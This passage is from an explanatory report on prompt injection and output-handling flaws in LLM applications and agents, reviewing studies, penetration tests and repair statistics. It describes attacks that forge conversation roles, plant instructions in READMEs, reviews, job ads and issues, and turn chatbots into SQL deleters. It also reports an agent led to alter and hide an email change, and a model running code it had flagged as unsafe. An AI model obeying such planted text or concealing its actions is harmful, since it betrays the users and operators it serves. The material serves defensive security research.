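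Stricter output validation is easy for the partial-refund calculator, which needs only numbers and a few arithmetic symbols. The developer can reject everything else or replace eval with a function that only does arithmetic. The AgentFuzz paper recommends the same kind of replacement. It also reports that the agent Bisheng accepted only certain numeric values before calling eval, so at least some developers had recognised the danger.

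Their data allow a rough estimate of how common such checks are. AgentFuzz identified 828 calls to sensitive functions in the 20 agents, and the researchers read 83 of the calls it had not reported as flaws. In 78 of these, a user could not control what reached the function. Four had strict checks, and one was a flaw that AgentFuzz had missed.

If the 83 are typical, the agents contain about 38 calls that a user's text could reach but that have an adequate check. About 44 others would lack one, including the 34 flaws that AgentFuzz found and about ten that it missed. By this estimate, developers had protected a little under half of the calls that needed it. The estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates from only four protected calls, and the true total could be anywhere from 15 to 93. It is still more informative than the number of flaws alone, because it also counts the calls that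 developers protected.

AgentFuzz also reports that developers often relied on instructions to the model where a check in code would have worked. In Microsoft's TaskWeaver, for example, the prompt instructed the planning model to reject risky requests. Exploiting 14 of the 34 flaws required prompt-injection techniques to get past such instructions or the model's own caution, and these techniques worked every time. Only five required getting around restrictions on the code itself.

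Aider asks its user to confirm before it opens a web address, but Lv and colleagues found that it doesn't check where the address leads. They planted the address of a cloud server's internal metadata service, which can give out credentials, in a README file, where it looked like a link to documentation. Once the user confirmed, Aider sent the request. Few people would recognise such an address, so an approval control like this can't replace a few lines of code that reject internal addresses.

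Ma and colleagues' 41 flaws show where else model output causes trouble:

| What the application does with the output | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Runs it as code or evaluates it as an expression | 20 |
| Runs it as a database query | 7 |
| Lets it choose a tool or the tool's arguments | 7 |
| Displays it on a page | 4 |
| Interprets its structure or passes it to other code | 3 |

Running code and queries accounts for 27 of the 41. This may be partly because such flaws are serious and easy to demonstrate, so people are more likely to report them. The seven tool-related flaws are closer to the wrongful refund.

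Even so, most of these scanners would probably miss the wrongful refund. The refund tool is meant to make payments, and it receives a valid order number and amount. To detect the flaw, a scanner would need a rule that customers may claim refunds only on their own orders. AgentLens tries to infer such rules from an agent's code, but the shop's developer never wrote this one down. A clean scan is therefore good evidence that a model's output can't easily reach eval, but only weakly supports the conclusion that the application checks everything it should.

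Adding a check later can also be difficult. Ma and colleagues tested automated repair agents on the flaws in their collection, and most of the patches either left the flaw open or broke the feature. Human developers may do better, but they also have to fix the flaw without breaking the feature, which is hard when the feature depends on running whatever the model writes.

### Which software the counts cover

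Advisories mainly cover software that other people install. If the shop discovers the missing ownership check in its refund assistant, it will fix the code on its own server and probably tell nobody outside the company, because no one else runs that code. Advisories therefore provide good evidence about frameworks, agents and model servers, but little about the thousands of private applications that companies build with them.

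A flaw in a framework can still affect those applications, but an application may never use the faulty function, or may run it in a sandbox. The LLMSmith study tested 51 applications that seemed likely to run model-written code and successfully attacked 17. Because it chose applications for this feature, the share that can be attacked is probably lower than a third among LLM-integrated applications in general.

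A large number of advisories may also reflect more scrutiny. Ma and colleagues took their 230 components from Huntr, a website that pays people to find flaws in AI software. AgentFuzz tested only agents with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, and AgentLens only those with more than 24,000. The developers of these popular agents may be more experienced than most, but the agents also tend to be larger and have more features, so it isn't clear whether little-known agents would be more or less secure.

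Publishing an advisory is also a sign of good practice. In a simple count of advisories, maintainers who investigate a report, release a fix and warn their users will look worse than those who ignore the report. Many problems also never result in an advisory. Nguyen and colleagues could link only about one in a thousand security discussions to a CVE number, although many of the other discussions did not describe a vulnerability.

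A fairer comparison would take a random sample of applications, list every place where model output reaches a sensitive function, and report the share of those places that have an adequate check. AgentFuzz's sample of 83 roughly allows this. Researchers would need access to the code, which companies rarely give, so most of the evidence on finished products comes from attacking them while they run.

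## Attacks on running applications

Researchers can also attack a running application as a malicious user would, usually without seeing its code. This tests the developer's choices together, including the system prompt, filters, tools and their permissions. But a tester who sees only the replies often has to guess which part failed.

In the wrongful refund, the model mistakenly requests the €900 payment and the application mistakenly pays it. The developer has full control over only the second mistake, so a test that checks just the model's reply misses the best evidence of the developer's security practices.

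Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, describe how eight familiar web weaknesses appear in LLM-integrated applications, using five documented cases and three constructed ones. Like the studies of security advisories, they find mostly ordinary flaws, which the model helps an attacker reach. In one documented case, DeepSeek's model decoded some text at the user's request, and its reply contained a script. The chat page should have escaped the reply but treated it as part of the page, so the browser ran the script. They also attacked their own application running on each of seven models, and success rates varied widely. An unsafe application can therefore pass a test just because its current model is hard to mislead.

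### Early tests of commercial applications

The best-known early test, reported in *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (2023), applied the attacks known at the time to ten commercial applications from a directory of popular AI tools. The attacks had partial success on only two. Some applications treated the attacker's text as material to analyse instead of a question to answer. Others required a particular format or ran out of time before showing a result. These obstacles protected the applications, but developers may have created them for other reasons.

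The researchers then built HouYi, a tool that infers what an application does from its replies, writes an attack to suit it, and revises the attack after each failure. They gave it five goals: revealing the system prompt, writing unrelated code, adding a word to a reply, writing spam, and asking users for personal information. HouYi achieved at least one of these in 31 of 36 applications (86%).

This is good evidence that a persistent user could divert most such applications from their purpose in 2023, but weaker evidence of harm. Several of the 31 applications were general chatbots, which are arguably meant to do things like write a short program, and Liu and colleagues had discounted similar successes in their first ten tests. They also attacked only through their own sessions and didn't plant text for other users to encounter, so the most likely victims were the vendors.

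An attack can expose a vendor's confidential system prompt, as HouYi did in 13 applications. The researchers used the prompt from Writesonic, a writing assistant, to build a copy of the application that gave strikingly similar answers. Vendors could also have to pay for strangers to use the model. For Parea, a free tool that improves prompts, the researchers estimated a possible loss of $259.20 a day, assuming that someone uses the service at its maximum rate around the clock.

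Ten vendors confirmed the findings, including Notion, whose product had over 20 million users. Parea replied that it was "aware of and addressing" prompt injection. Another vendor planned to add protection soon and asked the researchers for advice. At least these two vendors knew about the danger but had released their products without an adequate defence. The other 21 vendors did not confirm the findings, possibly because they disagreed with the report, fixed the problem quietly or never read the message.

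Five applications withstood HouYi. Three used models specialised for one task, one processed the model's output in several stages before displaying it, and one combined the model with a speech generator. None of these is clearly a security measure. Liu and colleagues warned that their successful attacks might stop working as vendors added protection and changed models, so the 86% is a figure for 2023 products, not a current rate.

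### When a question becomes a database query

The difference between a misled model and a harmful application is easier to see in database assistants. For *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Castro and colleagues (2023) built a small job-listings site with LangChain. This framework uses a model to turn a user's question into a database query, runs the query, and uses the model again to put the result into words. With LangChain's default prompt, the chatbot would delete the table of users if a visitor told it to.

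The researchers had given the chatbot full rights to the database, so the test doesn't show how many developers do the same. They then added rules to the prompt that forbade changing data or reading other users' records. These stopped simple attempts, but the researchers got around both rules. Six of their seven example attacks worked in all 30 attempts. The seventh used text planted in a job advertisement to make the chatbot report that there were no vacancies. It worked every time on the simpler version of the chatbot and 60% of the time on the agent version.

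The researchers repeated the attacks on other models, and in 2023 they could not reproduce one of them on GPT-4. In that attack, planted text makes the agent change a user's email address and then hide the change. The same kind of attack succeeded on GPT-4 in the 2025 version of the paper. The earlier failure showed that the attack needed more work, so a developer who took it as proof of safety would have been wrong.

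In the later version of *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025) found similar weaknesses in LlamaIndex, another framework, and tested five open-source applications. They ran the applications on their own machines to avoid harming anyone. Two hired security analysts each had up to three hours per application.

| Application | Changing data by asking | Distorting answers with planted text | Changing data with planted text |
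|---|---|---|---|
| dataherald | Blocked in code | Succeeded | Blocked in code |
| streamlit_agent-sql_db | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded with GPT-4 but not GPT-3.5 |
| streamlit_agent-mrkl | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| qabot | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Na2SQL | Succeeded | Succeeded | Not applicable, as it runs one query per question |

In dataherald, planted text could still mislead the model, but the application's code refused every query that would change data. This tool restriction limited the damage to a false answer. Na2SQL also blocked one kind of attack by running a single query per question, although its developer may have chosen that design for simplicity.

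None of the five applications had prompt rules about which user could read which records, so the analysts had none to bypass. Leaving them out is reasonable for a tool with one user but would be a serious flaw in a customer portal. The researchers used a small sample and favoured popular projects, so the results can't provide a failure rate for database assistants in general.

Pedro and colleagues reported the flaws and were still waiting for the developers' replies when the paper appeared. A follow-up article, *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), lists three CVE numbers from 2024 and 2025 for flaws of this type in popular frameworks. It also says that public reports of customer databases destroyed this way remain rare, and suggests this is because companies disclose little and the technology is new. Another possible reason is that few assistants open to the public have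 permission to delete anything.

### Counting chatbots on public websites

Many website owners add a chatbot without writing any LLM code. They install a plugin, choose some settings and perhaps edit a system prompt, which leaves many security decisions to the plugin's developer. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examines 17 of these plugins and the sites that used them.

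Seven of the plugins were for WordPress, the most widely used system for building websites. The researchers searched its plugin directory, which returned 116 results, and removed plugins that were rarely installed, did not run a chatbot, could not be customised with a site's own data, or did not work in a local test. They found ten more, which work on any website, through search engines and comparison articles. They left out large customer-service platforms such as Zendesk and Intercom, so the results don't apply to those.

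Each plugin leaves a recognisable piece of code in a web page. The researchers searched for this code in the August 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive covering 38.3 million registered domains, and found it on 10,417 sites. By April 2025 there were 17,474.

These sites all contain a plugin's code, but not all of them had a working chatbot. Of the 200 sites the researchers visited, 195 were online, 162 displayed a chatbot and 125 had one that answered. Chatbots worked on 39 of the 84 WordPress-plugin sites and 86 of the other 116. Applying those rates to the full list gives about 6,700 working chatbots in 2024. The most common fault on the WordPress sites was that the owner's OpenAI account had run out of credit, and owners who haven't noticed that their chatbot is broken are unlikely to notice an attack on it.

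### Forged conversations

A chatbot usually sends the model the earlier conversation along with each new message, and labels each part with a role. "System" marks the developer's instructions, "assistant" the model's earlier replies, "user" the visitor's messages, and "tool" the output of tools. Providers train models to give system messages the most authority, which offers some protection against prompt injection as long as the labels are correct.

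Eight of the 17 plugins, used on about 8,000 of the sites, sent the conversation history from the visitor's browser and did not check whether the visitor had altered it. A visitor could forge assistant messages in all eight, and could also add a system message in seven of them. If the online shop installed one of these seven, an attacker could send the fake note approving the €900 refund as a system message, with the same label as the shop's own instructions.

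The standard remedy is to keep the history on the server, or to sign each message so that the server can detect changes. This follows an old rule of web security that servers shouldn't trust data from the browser, which is also why an online shop shouldn't accept a price from a customer's browser. None of the eight plugins showed the forged messages in the site owner's control panel, so the owner had little chance of discovering the attack.

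Kaya and colleagues tested the weakness on 300 randomly chosen sites that used the most popular plugin, which they call P1. Asking for the system prompt worked on 1% of the sites. Forged messages raised the success rate to about 55%, and the researchers obtained prompts from 219 sites (73%) in total. The leaks did little harm, since 76% of the prompts were close to default templates. Almost all the prompts (97%) included an instruction to decline off-topic questions, but owners who kept the default text may never have considered misuse.

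The researchers then tested 11 models in a simulated water-bottle shop, away from real sites. In one attack, they tried to make the chatbot write an unrelated program. In the other, they tried to make it send a malicious link to a staff-wide chat channel, using a tool meant to send short notices to a different channel. The table gives the average success rates:

| System prompt | Unrelated task, ordinary message | Unrelated task, forged assistant message | Tool misuse, ordinary message | Tool misuse, forged assistant message |
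|---|---|---|---|---|
| No strict limits | 10% | 59% | 37% | 48% |
| Forbids unrelated tasks | 0% | 38% | 38% | 67% |
| Also forbids coding by name | 0% | 15% | 37% | 71% |

Forged messages made the attacks more successful in every case. Stricter prompts helped against unrelated tasks but not against misuse of the tool. One proposed defence, stricter tool instructions, cut success rates by 40% to 75% in tests. A simpler defence would be to set the channel in the application's code so that the model can't choose another one.

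These rates come from models available in 2025 and a few attacks that the researchers selected because they worked well in trials. They are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how often attacks would succeed on a real site. The rates also varied widely between models. With Google's Gemini models, the malicious link almost always got through, even from an ordinary message. With OpenAI's models, an ordinary message almost never worked, but a forged system message worked 30% to 60% of the time, depending on the system prompt.

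### Customer reviews in the chatbot's context

Fifteen of the plugins could copy text from the owner's website so the chatbot could answer questions about it. They did not separate the owner's text from reviews and comments written by strangers, which makes indirect prompt injection possible. Only one of the 15 gave the copied text the low-authority "tool" label. Seven labelled it "system", so a stranger's review could reach the model with the same authority as the owner's instructions.

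To see whether this happened in practice, Kaya and colleagues took 100 random online shops with working P1 chatbots. In the 36 shops that displayed customer reviews on their product pages, they asked the chatbot about complaints in the reviews, and 13 chatbots gave specific details. They planted no text of their own, so the 13% of all sampled shops measures exposure, not successful attacks. The true share is probably higher, because they asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots refused to discuss customers.

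When the study began in mid-2024, most of these chatbots could only produce text, which limited the harm an attack could do. P1 added tools in February 2025, and by April the researchers could see 144 chatbots using them. Of these, 42 had tools that the site's own developers had made, for example to look up orders. The researchers did not attack these tools because doing so might have changed real data. The study therefore has the least evidence about the most dangerous part of the system.

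### One maker's decision, thousands of websites

In October 2024, Kaya and colleagues told the makers of all eight plugins about the forged conversations, and four replied within three days. By December, P1 had moved the conversation history to its own servers. P2, the second most popular, now logs a warning when it detects a forged message but still accepts it, because "some plugin workflows rely on the ability to modify messages". The other six had not fixed the flaw when the paper appeared. The researchers had also warned P1 and P2 about text written by strangers in copied web pages, and neither had acted.

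P1's repair shows that one plugin maker can determine whether thousands of sites are vulnerable. In April 2025 the eight plugins were on about 13,300 sites, and about 7,600 of them used P1. The repair left about 5,700 sites with plugins that still accepted forged history. P1 processes conversations on its own servers, so site owners probably had nothing to install. They could not have fixed the flaw themselves, however carefully they wrote their system prompts.

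The flaw had gone unnoticed for nearly two years. P2 and another affected plugin each had more than ten CVEs for ordinary web flaws, so security researchers had examined them, but apparently had not checked how the plugins handled conversations.

### Two penetration tests of company agents

In a penetration test, specialists attack a product with its owner's permission. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two such tests, which IBM Research carried out in 2025 on unnamed proprietary agents.

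One product helped developers fix faults reported on GitHub. When a developer tagged a report, the assistant read it, examined the code and proposed a fix. The other product let customers build chatbot agents with ready-made or custom tools. In both cases, the testers gained control of the container, an isolated environment for running software.

| | Fault-fixing assistant | Agent-building platform |
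|---|---|---|
| How the testers ran commands | Text planted in a fault report led the model to misuse permitted commands | The platform's tools ran any Python code |
| Outgoing network connections | Not blocked | Not restricted |
| What the container exposed | Stored copies of customers' code | Certificates, internal service addresses and data from earlier sessions |

On the platform, the model identified a piece of code as potentially unsafe and then ran it anyway. Refusing would have made little difference, because users could also run code through a test feature for custom tools, which bypassed the model. The platform was meant to run users' code, so the serious mistake was running it in a container that had access to so much.

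The developers of the fault-fixing assistant said that anyone who tagged a report was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But the testers could hide instructions in parts of a report that the model received and GitHub didn't display, so the person adding the tag could not have agreed to them. Adding the tag allowed the assistant to start work but gave nobody a chance to check its commands.

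The same team had written a list of permitted commands that excluded the ones it considered dangerous. But the list matched commands against fixed patterns, and some permitted commands could start others. The team had also assumed that infrastructure safe for ordinary applications would be safe for agents. The monitoring raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

Eykholt and colleagues recommend four kinds of control. Sandboxes should run agents with few privileges and block unapproved network connections. Access rules should depend on the current task and user, so that an agent working on one customer's code cannot open another's. Applications should check text going into and out of the model, and validate each tool call. Logs should record what the agent tried to do and why. The sandbox and access rules are the most convincing because, unlike input filters,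 they still work after an attack has misled the model.

The testers chose two products and had the source code for the fault-fixing assistant, although they say a determined attacker could have managed without it. They don't report how many flaws the owners repaired. The results show that company reviews can miss basic isolation mistakes, but not how often they do.

To see whether agents had improved since, the same researchers reviewed the design of OpenClaw in February 2026. They found several layers of defence, including permission lists and sandboxes, but OpenClaw's main session ran outside a sandbox by default, with the user's privileges. Because OpenClaw is a different, open-source product, the review provides little evidence about whether the two companies' agents became safer.

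### When an attack fails

When testers find no way into an application, they may have used the wrong kind of attack. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested recent defences with planted instructions, which succeeded less than 1% of the time. They then planted false data that imitated information from a trusted source, such as the name of a message's sender, and up to 50% of these attacks succeeded. The defences separated instructions from data but did not distinguish trustworthy data from untrustworthy data.

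In the shop, an attacker could write an email containing text that the model processed as a second email from another customer. The model might then request a refund on that customer's order without following any planted instruction. The ownership check would still stop the payment if it took the sender's identity from the mail system rather than from the model.

Choi and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on well-known browser and coding agents. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, which means they accepted them but had not necessarily fixed their products. The makers of Nanobrowser, a browser agent, had not yet replied.

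Results for one product may also not apply to another. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) tested seven programs that connect models to MCP servers. The researchers planted malicious instructions in tool descriptions, which the model reads when deciding which tool to call. Claude Desktop had strong safeguards, while the code editor Cursor was highly susceptible to several of the attacks. A developer whose MCP server passes tests in one program could therefore still put users of another at risk. All seven programs receive updates, so the comparison may already be out of date.

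### How many findings companies repair

The best published figures on fixes come from Cobalt, which sells penetration tests. The Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analysed more than 16,500 of Cobalt's tests at nearly 3,000 organisations. It rated 32% of findings from AI and LLM tests as high risk, compared with 12% of findings from all tests. Organisations had resolved 38% of the high-risk AI and LLM findings, the lowest share for any type of test.

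If an LLM test produced 100 findings, about 32 would be high risk, and the organisation would have repaired about 12 of those and left 20 unrepaired. That repair rate is well above the previous year's 21%.

The ranking by type of test is the safest evidence that LLM flaws stay open more often. The report's other repair rates aren't fair comparisons for the 38%. The typical organisation resolves 86% of its high-risk findings, but the 38% appears to describe all high-risk AI and LLM findings taken together, so a few organisations with many unrepaired flaws could lower it without affecting the 86%. The overall repair rate of 52% includes minor findings, while the 38% covers only high-risk ones.

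These figures don't show whether companies take longer to repair LLM flaws. The Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025) found that companies repaired serious flaws of all kinds much faster than in 2017, although the share they ever repaired had hardly changed. A low repair rate for LLM flaws could partly reflect how new the tests are, since companies have had less time to fix recently reported flaws.

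Cobalt has an interest in these numbers looking alarming. Its 2026 announcement, *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, puts the repair gap next to an advertisement for its report. Cyentia's analysis is independent, but the data come from Cobalt's customers, who may care more about security than most organisations, or may have bought a test only because a client or regulator required it.

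A single repair rate also combines very different problems. The shop's developer could add the missing ownership check in an afternoon and mark that finding as resolved. A finding that a customer's email can mislead the model might stay open indefinitely, even after the ownership check has made the problem almost harmless.
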